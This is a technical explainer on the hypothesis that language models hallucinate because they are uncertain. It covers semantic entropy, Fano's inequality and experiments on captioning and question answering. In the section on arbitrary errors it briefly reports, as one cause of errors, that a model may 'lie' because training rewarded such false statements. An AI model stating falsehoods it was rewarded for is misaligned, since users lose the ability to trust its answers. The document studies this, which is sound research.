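# Do language models hallucinate because they are uncertain what to say next?

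## What the hypothesis claims

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing at each step which token could plausibly come next. Many of its answers are right, but others are fluent and false, such as a legal precedent that no court ever set, and are written in the same tone as the right ones. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations, and one explanation for them is uncertainty. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, write that a model which is uncertain about the meaning of the tokens it will generate next "is likely to start hallucinating". Because this uncertainty is about meaning, a model that could merely word the same fact in several ways does not count as uncertain.

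The four authors, at the Johannes Kepler University Linz, offer this hypothesis as a conjecture. Their paper is about a method for measuring a model's uncertainty, and the conjecture is their reason for building one. For the causal part, they cite Xiao and Wang's *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021), which studied programs that caption images and programs that turn tables into sentences. Other researchers had explained hallucination separately for each task, blaming an over-reliance on habits of language in captioning and a shift to unfamiliar subject matter in translation. Xiao and Wang thought these explanations all involved predictive uncertainty, meaning how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible continuations. They measured it on single tokens. The Linz hypothesis combines their idea with an emphasis on meaning, which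 comes from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar's *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023).

In under two years, the hypothesis narrowed from a claim about hallucination in general to a claim about one kind of it. *How many Opinions does your LLM have?* (2024), an earlier workshop paper on the same method, suggests without qualification that hallucinations "result from predictive uncertainty". The introduction to the 2024 preprint says "mainly caused by". When the work appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, as *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation*, it called predictive uncertainty "one of the main causes". Later that year, *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, by the same four people (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), tied predictive uncertainty to "a specific subset of hallucinations".

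### How a model produces text

A model takes the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software that runs the model then picks one token. It can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, or it can always take the most probable token, a procedure that engineers call greedy decoding. It adds the token to the text and repeats the whole step with the longer text, until the answer ends. The probability of a complete answer *s* to a question *x* is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in the light of the tokens before it:

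p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | x, s₁) × p(s₃ | x, s₁, s₂) × …

Readers see the tokens a model chose but not their probabilities. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. Suppose the wrong answer has a probability of 0.55 and the right one 0.45. Random sampling will then produce the wrong answer 55% of the time, and greedy decoding will produce it every time. With either method, the reader can't tell from the output that the two answers were almost equally likely.

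### Entropy over words and entropy over meanings

The usual measure of how widely a distribution spreads is its entropy. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Take a model that gives three possible tokens the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.05, or about 0.11 nats once the rounding is put right. If the three tokens have one third each, it is ln 3, about 1.10 nats, the highest value that three options allow. A distribution with all its probability on one option has an entropy of 0. Token entropy is this quantity for the next token.

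Token entropy is a poor measure of the uncertainty the hypothesis is about, because the same thing can be said in many ways. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris". If each reply has a probability of one third, the entropy over these strings is 1.10 nats, the same as if the model were equally likely to name any of three different cities. But the three replies form a single meaning cluster, a set of answers that say the same thing in different words. That cluster has all the probability, so the entropy over meanings is 0.

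Kuhn and colleagues define semantic entropy as the entropy over clusters of answers with the same meaning. They estimate it by sampling answers and grouping those that imply one another. They also work through two distributions with the same probabilities but different words, which appear below the Paris case.

| Answers and their probabilities | Entropy over strings (nats) | Entropy over meanings (nats) |
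|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 1/3, "It's Paris" 1/3, "France's capital Paris" 1/3 | 1.10 | 0 |
| "Paris" 0.5, "Rome" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Only the middle row describes a model that is seriously uncertain about the capital. Semantic entropy can distinguish this row from the last one, which entropy over strings cannot do. Neither quantity measures whether the favoured answer is true. A model that put 0.98 on "London" would have very low entropy by both measures.

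### Two sources of uncertainty, and two ways to score it

A distribution can be wide for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data or the question. For example, a model asked to name a French city has to divide its probability among dozens of correct answers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and only this kind has an obvious connection with false statements.

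Xiao and Wang separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by comparing several models trained for the same task. They give an example with three models and three tokens. In one case, every model gives each token a probability of one third. Each model has an entropy of 1.10 nats, and because the models agree, the uncertainty is wholly aleatoric. In the other case, each model gives a probability of 0.98 to a different token. Each model's entropy is only 0.11 nats, so someone who had just one of them would see near-certainty. But the average of the three distributions again gives each token one third, with an entropy of 1.10 nats. Xiao and Wang count the mean of the individual entropies, 0.11, as aleatoric and the remaining 0.99 as epistemic.

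Aichberger and colleagues use "aleatoric semantic uncertainty" for the semantic entropy of a single model's distribution, whatever made it wide. A model that divides its probability among several drug targets because it never learned the right one therefore has high aleatoric uncertainty in their sense, though this would ordinarily be called high epistemic uncertainty.

Calibration and AUROC are two measures of how good an uncertainty estimate is. Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities, stated or computed, match how often its answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% should be correct. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score such as entropy ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends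 only on order, a model that gave 99% to all its right answers and 95% to all its wrong ones would have a perfect AUROC but be poorly calibrated.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or that its source does not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the long disagreement behind this two-part definition. Researchers in machine translation first used the word for translations unrelated to the original text. In summarisation it came to cover anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. As models began to answer questions without a source document, the word shifted towards false statements about the world.

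The same sentence can count as a hallucination in one of these senses but not in another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation specify what counts as true and which source takes precedence in a conflict.

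Aichberger and colleagues use their own definition of hallucination, which covers text that stems from facts that are contradictory or non-existent in the training data or the prompt. On the natural reading, this defines hallucination partly by its cause. A falsehood that a model learned from data that repeated it consistently would not count. Excluding such falsehoods would make the link between hallucination and uncertainty easier to defend than if the definition covered false statements in general.

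Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, restrict the term differently, counting only confident errors as hallucinations and excluding answers that admit doubt. They audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of these papers' first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty and 4 reported having done so in their own work.

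"Confabulation" is a worse term because papers define it in conflicting ways. Farquhar and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the random draws. Kim and colleagues use it for an error that persists however the question is rephrased or the decoding is changed. The sotorasib answer fits only the first definition, since some draws give the right target. "Arbitrary error" is a plainer name for a wrong answer that changes with the seed. A "consistent error" is a wrong answer that stays the same when the question is repeated.

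### Uncertainty in the distribution and uncertainty in words

Kim and colleagues call an answer confident when it contains no expression of doubt. The Linz hypothesis is about the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, which the wording may not reflect. For example, the sotorasib model can state "KRAS G12D" without hedging even when it gives the alternative nearly equal probability. Kim and colleagues would call that error confident, although it is uncertain as measured by semantic entropy.

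A model can also express uncertainty in words when its distribution shows none. Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by printing "I don't know". A model that abstained on every draw would have a semantic entropy of 0, since all its answers would mean the same thing. So a finding that hallucinations are "confident", or that models "express uncertainty", can't be used to judge the hypothesis until we know whether the researchers measured the model's words or its distribution.

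### Four readings of the hypothesis

The claim that an uncertain model is likely to start hallucinating can mean at least four things:

- Uncertainty predicts hallucination.
- Uncertainty causes hallucination.
- Uncertainty causes all hallucination, or nearly all.
- Uncertainty causes one kind of hallucination only, the arbitrary error.

The least demanding version of the hypothesis is that a model's uncertainty predicts its hallucinations. This claim would fail if false answers were as common when the model's entropy is low as when it is high, so that AUROC stayed near 0.5. It can hold despite many exceptions, and it doesn't explain why uncertainty and hallucination occur together. Farquhar and colleagues report that LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, a model from 2023, gave a different function for the protein STARD10 each time they sampled an answer. The spread in the model's possible answers may have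 led to the false statements, or the model may have learned too little about the protein, which caused both.

To choose between those accounts, researchers would have to change the uncertainty and leave everything else alone. If they narrowed a model's distribution without giving it any new facts, and it still produced just as many falsehoods, that would count against the claim that uncertainty is the cause. A defender might object that the experiment removed the spread but left the ignorance, which is what caused the falsehoods. This objection seems fair, but it concedes a lot, because if the missing fact is the cause, then the spread is only a symptom.

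One well-attested hallucination that the model produces with high probability or low semantic entropy is enough to refute the claim that all hallucinations come from uncertainty. Refuting "nearly all" or "mainly" requires a count of such cases. Xiao and Wang wrote at the outset that a "very confident model" can still produce hallucinated information. They show why by splitting the entropy of the next token into a part from suitable tokens and a part from unsuitable ones, and find no monotonic relation between total entropy and the chance of hallucinating. Ten suitable tokens with probability 0.1 each give an entropy of 2.30 nats and no chance of hallucination at that step, while one unsuitable token at 0.98 and two suitable ones at 0.01 each give 0.11 nats and a 0.98 chance of hallucination.

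Someone could still defend the claim that all hallucinations come from uncertainty. A model might be epistemically uncertain even when it hallucinates with high confidence, as with the three models that each put 0.98 on a different token. But this defense depends on an independent measurement of epistemic uncertainty. Without one, a statement would count as uncertain merely because it was false, and no observation could count against the claim.

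Restricting the hypothesis to arbitrary errors makes the association true by definition, because an answer that changes with the random seed must come from a distribution with some spread over meanings. The association therefore cannot serve as evidence. The causal claim can still fail, in the way just described. The claim that only arbitrary errors arise from uncertainty would also fail if consistent errors turned out to arise from it too, perhaps from a kind of uncertainty that a single model's distribution does not show. Testers can also mistake arbitrary errors for consistent ones, since greedy decoding would make the sotorasib error look perfectly consistent. And if arbitrary errors proved to be a small share of what current models get wrong, the hypothesis could be true and still explain little of hallucination.

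## The case for uncertainty as the common cause

Xiao and Wang called predictive uncertainty the "common theme" of other researchers' explanations for hallucination in separate tasks. For image captioning, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) blamed both misread images and learned language patterns. For programs that turn structured data into sentences, Nie and colleagues (2019) blamed training sets whose sentences often don't match the data paired with them. For machine translation, Müller and colleagues blamed domain shift, which is a change to unfamiliar kinds of text.

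Each of the three problems could widen a model's distribution. A captioning model that can't distinguish candles from a cake will give both words some probability. If the training sentences often add facts missing from the tables, a model learns that many details may come next, and the table won't help it choose among them. A translation model that meets unfamiliar text has learned little that would favour one continuation over another. Xiao and Wang cite earlier work on computer vision as evidence that domain shift and mismatched data raise epistemic uncertainty. On their account, the older explanations describe different causes of uncertainty, and the uncertainty then leads to the false statement. A single remedy aimed at uncertainty might therefore work for all these tasks.

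### Suitable and unsuitable tokens

Xiao and Wang write the entropy of the next token as two sums:

H = −Σ p ln p (over suitable tokens) − Σ p ln p (over unsuitable tokens)

A token is unsuitable if it would add false information at that point in the text. Suppose a photograph shows a man on a motorcycle, the caption so far is "a man riding a", and the model gives "motorcycle" a probability of 0.5, "bike" 0.3, "horse" 0.1 and "cow" 0.1. The two suitable words contribute 0.71 nats to the entropy and the two unsuitable ones 0.46. If the software draws the next word at random according to these probabilities, the chance of a hallucination is 0.2, the combined probability of "horse" and "cow".

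The second sum, which covers the unsuitable tokens, is the one that matters for hallucination. It must be close to zero whenever the chance of hallucinating is close to zero, but it can also be close to zero when that chance is high. A single unsuitable token with a probability of 0.98 adds only 0.02 nats, so even this part of the entropy does not rise steadily with the chance of a hallucination. Computing the two sums separately also requires knowing which tokens are unsuitable, and anyone who knew that would not need the entropy to detect hallucinations. Experimenters therefore measure the total.

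Xiao and Wang's intuition for why the total should be informative is that a wider distribution is more likely to put some probability on unsuitable tokens. If there are *k* suitable tokens, a distribution confined to them has an entropy of at most ln *k*, which it reaches when they are all equally probable. Any entropy above ln *k* therefore means that some probability lies on an unsuitable token. With ten suitable tokens the limit is 2.30 nats, and with only one it is 0, so any entropy at all implies some chance of a hallucination. But *k* is usually unknown, and it can be large because many different words can begin an acceptable continuation. For single tokens, then, the reasoning supports only a tendency for hallucination to become more likely as entropy rises.

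### The experiments of 2021

Xiao and Wang tested for this tendency in four image-captioning models. Three were recurrent networks, an older design, and the fourth was a transformer, the design on which current language models are built. All four were trained on MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Xiao and Wang sorted the object words in the generated captions by their token entropy and counted how many named something that was not in the photograph. The share of hallucinated objects rose with entropy in every model. They then did the same for verbs such as "holding" and "eating", labelling 400 cases per model by hand. The table gives the percentage of verbs in each entropy band that did not fit the picture.

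| Token entropy | FC | Att2In | BUTD | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| 2.4 to 3.2 | 12.9 | 6.6 | 12.8 | 8.8 |
| 3.2 to 4.0 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 12.0 |
| Above 4.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 25.5 | 43.8 |

The trend is steep and almost unbroken, though the highest bands may contain few verbs. The transformer's 43.75% is what 7 wrong verbs out of 16 would give. Even at entropies above 4.0, most verbs in every model were correct. The transformer also had the lowest overall rate of hallucinated objects of the four models, even though it did worst at high entropy. A model's overall rate therefore depends on how often it is uncertain as well as how often it errs when uncertain.

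Xiao and Wang give some example captions, which they note they picked by hand. The BUTD model produced the word "cake" with an entropy of 0.09 for a picture of a bride and groom cutting their wedding cake, and with an entropy of 5.29 for a picture with candles in the background that resembled cakes. It also correctly identified a motorcycle covered in vines, with an entropy of 4.80.

Xiao and Wang also measured epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately by comparing several copies of each model. Hallucination had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.36 with epistemic uncertainty and 0.13 to 0.30 with aleatoric uncertainty. They call both correlations weak, and even 0.36 corresponds to only about 13% of the variance. The epistemic correlation was higher in all four models, as a defender of the hypothesis would hope, although for FC the gap was only 0.313 against 0.299.

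The results for table descriptions look more dramatic. Xiao and Wang trained a recurrent network on ToTTo, a set of Wikipedia tables with one-sentence descriptions, and averaged the token entropy over each sentence it generated. They compared the 5% of sentences with the lowest average, the middle 5% and the 5% with the highest. Annotators judged 99.0% of the lowest-entropy sentences faithful to the table, 78.9% of the middle group and 41.3% of the highest-entropy group. But fluency fell almost as fast, from 100% to 87.3% and then 46.0%. Many of the failures in the highest-entropy group may therefore have been garbled text rather than the fluent falsehoods that the hypothesis is meant to explain.

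### Penalising uncertainty during generation

If uncertainty leads to hallucination, steering a model away from uncertain text should reduce it. Xiao and Wang tried this by changing beam search, a procedure that keeps a fixed number of partial sentences in play. At each step the software extends every one of them by every possible token, scores the results by their log probability, and keeps the best. Uncertainty-aware beam search subtracts a penalty from the score of each candidate sentence *y* for an input *x*:

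score(y) = ln p(y | x) − λ u(y | x)

Here *u* is the uncertainty added up over the sentence, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ordinary beam search. As λ rises, the search can choose a slightly less probable sentence if the model was less uncertain at each step. The uncertainty can be epistemic, aleatoric or the total of the two. The weights for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are on different scales because the quantities differ in size. Xiao and Wang report these settings, among others, for the BUTD captioning model:

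| Uncertainty penalised | λ | Hallucinations | Objects mentioned | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.5% | 7,328 | 0% |
| Epistemic | 20 | 4.9% | 7,078 | 0.2% |
| Epistemic | 80 | 3.6% | 6,493 | 4.6% |
| Aleatoric | 1.0 | 4.7% | 6,800 | 1.0% |
| Aleatoric | 4.0 | 4.1% | 4,349 | 28.4% |

Penalising either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty reduced hallucination, but the epistemic penalty damaged the captions less. A heavy aleatoric penalty rewards low entropy everywhere, even where several wordings are fine, and it pushed the model towards captions such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". In one successful case, the original caption placed a vase of flowers on a non-existent table, and the new one omitted the table and gave the correct colour of the flowers.

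But the captions' similarity to human ones, measured by a standard score called CIDEr, dropped as λ rose. If the hallucination rate is a share of the objects mentioned, the table's counts imply that the strongest epistemic penalty cut hallucinated objects from about 403 to 234, but also cut some 666 correct ones, roughly four for every hallucination removed.

The benefit was smaller and less certain on the Wikipedia tables. The share of faithful sentences rose from 79% without a penalty to 84% at λ = 10, then fell to 80% at λ = 20, while fluency fell from 92% to 83% and then 73%. Each figure comes from 100 sentences, so a difference of five points could easily be chance. Xiao and Wang observed that the penalised model left out uncertain statements, whether or not they were correct. If uncertainty is correlated with falsehood, removing uncertain claims will remove some false ones even if uncertainty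 doesn't cause the errors, so this experiment adds less to the causal case than it might seem.

### What an uncertain model falls back on

A correlation between entropy and hallucination doesn't explain why an uncertain model produces something false instead of something vague. In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) suggest that when a model is uncertain how to continue, it gives too much probability to text that was frequent in its training data, regardless of what the source document contains. Frequent phrases are likely to be fluent and plausible, which would explain why the resulting errors read well.

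The evidence comes from 500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles in which annotators had marked the words that the article did not support. The researchers ran two summarisation models over these summaries and computed the token entropy at each position. In the weaker model, mean entropy was 4.20 at the first word of an unsupported passage and 3.69 at supported words. In the stronger model, it was 3.12 and 2.39. However, the annotated sentences were the dataset's reference summaries, so the experiment shows that models are more uncertain where a published summary departs from its article. This is only indirect evidence about what the models invent themselves.

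Van der Poel and colleagues base their remedy on this mechanism. When the entropy rises above a threshold, they subtract from each token's score a multiple of its log probability under a second model that has not seen the article. This lowers the scores of words that are common in general relative to words that the article makes likely. The method barely changed the overlap with the reference summaries. One automatic measure of factual accuracy improved in both models (from 0.155 to 0.167 and from 0.126 to 0.128), and another got worse in both (from 0.221 to 0.193 and from 0.232 to 0.227). The researchers trust the first measure more because its underlying model was trained on this kind of summary, but the results are still too mixed to establish their mechanism.

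### Token entropy in recent models

These systems were all small and built for one task. The same pattern appears, though less consistently, in newer vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) reports a mean entropy of 3.27 for 589 hallucinated nouns in image descriptions and 1.95 for 2,949 correct ones, which closely parallels the 2021 captioning result.

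*Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured entropy while Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned step by step about images. At the first hallucinated token, entropy jumped by an average of 0.245 from one token to the next, compared with an average change of 0.012 at random positions in correct answers. The jump fits the idea that hallucination starts in a moment of uncertainty, but the comparison is not quite fair. A hallucination tends to begin at a content word, where entropy may jump anyway, while a random position often falls in the middle of a phrase. Over whole answers, the pattern was reversed: correct answers had higher entropy throughout, and the longest stretch of low entropy was longer in hallucinated answers (21.4 against 17.6). A defender of the uncertainty explanation can accept both findings by limiting the claim to the moment when the falsehood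 begins, but then average entropy over an answer is the wrong measure.

One result goes directly against the hypothesis. In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used token entropy to predict which words named absent objects. On 50 photographs, they got an AUROC of 0.380, which is worse than chance and means that hallucinated words usually had lower entropy than the others. The sample is small and the models are older. The choice of comparison may also explain the result. Only about 1.2% of the tokens were labeled as hallucinations, so Zhao and colleagues seem to have compared hallucinated objects with every other kind of token, while Xiao and Wang compared objects with objects. Still, anyone using token entropy to detect hallucinations would face the harder task of telling hallucinated objects apart from all other tokens.

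The widest recent comparison suggests that the link between uncertainty and hallucination depends on the length of the answer. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on five sets of questions about images. One of the scores they used was the highest token entropy in each answer. Its AUROC was 0.75 for short answers but 0.57 for long ones, barely better than guessing. On the same long answers, semantic entropy reached 0.72 and a refinement of it reached 0.74. They point out that whether a long answer is correct depends much less on the entropy of any single token.

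### From many meanings to a floor on error

Aichberger and colleagues obtain the probability of a meaning cluster *c* by adding up the probabilities of all the answers *s* in it:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over all s in c

Moving from tokens to meanings makes the argument from uncertainty much stronger. There may be dozens of suitable next tokens, but many factual questions have exactly one right meaning. Suppose this is so, and suppose the software draws an answer at random from the model's distribution. Call the right meaning c*. All the probability that does not go to c* goes to something else, so the error rate is

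e = 1 − p(c* | x) ≥ 1 − max p(c | x)

The inequality holds because the right meaning cannot be more probable than the largest cluster. Applying it does not require knowing which answer is right. If a model's answers fall into five clusters with probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, at least 70% of the sampled answers are wrong. The share is 70% if the first cluster is right, 90% if the last one is, and 100% if none of them is.

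This bound uses the size of the largest cluster. The hypothesis is about uncertainty, which researchers usually measure by entropy, and a result from information theory makes the connection. In the 1950s Robert Fano derived an inequality that relates entropy to the chance of error. Applied to this case, it reads

H ≤ h(e) + e ln(K − 1)

where *H* is the semantic entropy, *K* is the number of clusters including the right one, and h(e) = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability *e*. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the general result in two steps, which carry over easily. Imagine trying to find out which meaning the model sampled. First ask whether it was the right one, which settles an uncertainty of h(e). In the fraction *e* of cases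 where it was not, there are K − 1 meanings left, and the uncertainty among them is at most ln(K − 1). The total uncertainty can be no greater than these two amounts together.

The five clusters have an entropy of 1.54 nats, close to the maximum of ln 5, or 1.61. The smallest error rate that satisfies the inequality is about 64%. This is a little below the 70% calculated directly from the probabilities, because the entropy contains less information than they do. For other distributions over five clusters, an entropy of 0.5 nats implies that at least 11% of sampled answers are wrong, an entropy of 1.0 nats implies at least 29%, and the maximum implies 80%. High semantic entropy therefore implies a high error rate on any question with one right answer. This follows from arithmetic, so it is as true of the newest models as of those from 2021.

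*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) also applies Fano's inequality to language models, but it uses the entropy of the true answer given the question and its context, not the spread of the model's answers. It shows that errors are unavoidable unless a model's output carries enough information about the true answer. Although this sounds similar to the Linz hypothesis, it does not support it, because a model could fall short of this requirement while giving the same wrong answer every time.

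### Where the argument stops

Fano's inequality sets a minimum for the error rate but no maximum. If a model puts a probability of 0.98 on the wrong capital, the minimum is 2%, but the actual error rate is at least 98%. The minimum can be below the actual error rate even when the model is clearly uncertain. In the earlier sotorasib example, the model puts a probability of 0.55 on the wrong target and 0.45 on the right one. Both bounds give a minimum of 45%, but 55% of the sampled answers are wrong.

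*Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) derives upper as well as lower bounds on error from a broader family of entropies, and some of them are tighter than Fano's. But the upper bounds apply to the smallest error achievable by an ideal guesser who knows the correct probabilities and always picks the most likely option. A language model's probabilities may be badly wrong. Low entropy would guarantee mostly true answers only if the model were also well calibrated, and near-certain hallucinations show that models sometimes aren't.

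The argument also assumes that the software samples from the model's probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the model in the five-cluster example always gives the same answer, so it is either always right or always wrong on that question. Over many questions, calibration would again support the argument. If a well-calibrated model has the same five probabilities on a thousand different questions, its most probable meaning is right on about 300 of them, so always choosing it would still produce about 700 wrong answers.

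A setting called temperature (*T*) allows decoding to fall between random sampling and greedy decoding. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens. Suppose that each of the five meanings is a single-token answer. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of the most likely answer rises from 0.30 to about 0.85, and the entropy falls from 1.54 to 0.48 nats, although the model's knowledge is unchanged. The error rate drops from 70% to 15% if that answer is right, but rises from 75% to 86% if the second most likely answer is right. Seifi and colleagues found that temperature also affected entropy measurements in practice. On short answers, the highest token entropy had an AUROC of only 0.62 when they computed it at 0.1, the temperature at which the models answered.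 The 0.75 reported above required a second pass at a temperature of 1.

A model can also fail to give the correct answer without hallucinating. If the cluster with a probability of 0.30 consists of replies such as "I don't know", and the one with 0.25 is correct, then 75% of the sampled answers are not correct but only 45% assert something false. The floor therefore applies to hallucination only if the model always commits to an answer.

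The assumption of a single right meaning is the most restrictive one. If two of the five meanings are acceptable, the floor falls from 70% to 1 − (0.30 + 0.25), or 45%. If three are, it falls to 25%, and if all five are acceptable, the model can be highly uncertain and never wrong. Scarlett and Cevher give a more general version of Fano's inequality that covers such cases. For *m* acceptable meanings out of *K*, it becomes

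H ≤ h(e) + (1 − e) ln m + e ln(K − m)

With an error rate of 0, this reduces to H ≤ ln *m*, the same ceiling as for suitable tokens. Semantic entropy forces errors only to the extent that it exceeds this ceiling, which is the most that *m* acceptable answers can account for. For a date or a drug target, *m* is 1 and the ceiling is 0. For a request to recommend a novel or summarise a report, *m* is unknown, so the minimum error rate cannot be computed.

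## The narrower view that uncertainty explains arbitrary errors only

Farquhar and colleagues argue that uncertainty over meanings marks only one kind of hallucination, the arbitrary error, so low entropy does not guarantee a true answer. A model may also repeat an error that was common in its training data, such as a popular misconception. It may "lie" (the quotation marks are theirs) because its training rewarded false statements of that kind. Or its reasoning may fail in the same way every time.

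Farquhar and colleagues think it "unhelpful" to call all of these errors hallucinations, because errors that look similar can have different causes and need different treatment. Suppose a model names the wrong target for a drug. If the answer is arbitrary, software can detect this by asking again, and then withhold the answer, warn the user or look the drug up. If the model learned the wrong target from hundreds of copied web pages, asking again will produce the same answer, and a search may turn up the same pages. If the false answer earned a reward in training, better data won't help much as long as the reward stays.

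Their paper defines arbitrary errors by behaviour, as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, but later describes them by origin, as hallucinations "caused by a lack of LLM knowledge". These two descriptions don't always cover the same errors. A model that has learned nothing about a protein might still strongly favour one guess, and so give the same wrong answer each time. And a model that slips at a different step each time it does a long calculation will give varying wrong totals, although it isn't missing any fact. Repeated sampling can show that the answers vary, but not whether a lack of knowledge is the cause.

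How consistently a model repeats an error is also a matter of degree. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with a probability of 0.9, ten samples will all give that answer about 35% of the time, and the error will look consistent. A hundred samples would almost certainly include other answers.

### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn and colleagues published the first version of the method in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues revised it the following year. For each question, the 2024 version has five steps:

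1. Sample ten answers at a temperature of 1, changing only the random seed.
2. Test whether the answers entail one another. One answer entails another if, given the question, the second must be true whenever the first is.
3. Put answers that entail each other in both directions into the same meaning cluster.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
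5. Compute the entropy of these totals.

The entailment test has to include the question because the word "Paris" makes a claim only in context, such as in reply to a question about France's capital. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues tested entailment with GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, because its results agreed well with those of human raters. The software compares each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster, assuming that if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C.

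Take the sotorasib question, with invented counts. Of ten sampled answers, six name KRAS G12C, three name KRAS G12D and one names EGFR, another protein that cancer drugs target. If the answers arrive in that order, grouping them takes 12 comparisons instead of the 45 needed for all pairs. In the simplest version of the method, the probability of each cluster is its share of the answers:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

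The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The score applies to the question, not to any particular answer, so if the model's final answer is KRAS G12C, which is correct, it gets the same warning as KRAS G12D would have.

This version, called discrete semantic entropy, needs only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues devised it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time, and found that it performed about as well as the standard version, which uses token probabilities corrected for length. Without the correction, if each token had a probability of 0.5, a two-token answer would have a probability of 0.25 and a ten-token answer about 0.001. The correction takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.5 for both answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the correction has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

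The 2023 version by Kuhn and colleagues differed in the last step, where it averaged the negative logarithms of the clusters' probabilities, giving every cluster the same weight. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this gives 1.34 nats instead of 0.90, because the single EGFR answer counts as much as the six correct ones. Aichberger and colleagues objected that the 2023 measure lacked "proper theoretical grounding" and derived semantic entropy from established uncertainty measures for classifiers, programs that choose from a fixed list of options. They also steer the sampling towards alternative meanings instead of relying on chance to produce them.

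### The original tests

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of models from 2022, on two sets of questions. The models had to answer the trivia questions in TriviaQA from memory, while CoQA supplied a passage that contained the answer. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question from the largest model they used and counted the distinct meanings among them.

| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
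| Meanings per question, right answers | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Meanings per question, wrong answers | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of the number of meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |

On both sets, the spread of meanings was wider when the model answered wrongly, but the difference was much smaller when it had a passage to read. Even just counting the meanings predicted errors fairly well on the trivia questions.

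Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test, with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, all from 2023. They put five sets of questions to each, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and primary-school arithmetic. This made 30 combinations of model and task. The models answered in single sentences, and GPT-4 compared these with reference answers. The mean AUROC of semantic entropy was well above that of its three rivals:

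| Score | How it works | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over the meanings of the sampled answers | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model sees its own sampled answers and gives a probability that the main one is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Entropy over the sampled answers as strings, corrected for length | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | Logistic regression predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer is right | 0.687 |

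Semantic entropy's advantage was steady across model families and sizes, with scores between 0.78 and 0.81, while the classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different set. Farquhar and colleagues regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors, because the wrong answers in the test also included consistent ones, which it is not designed to find.

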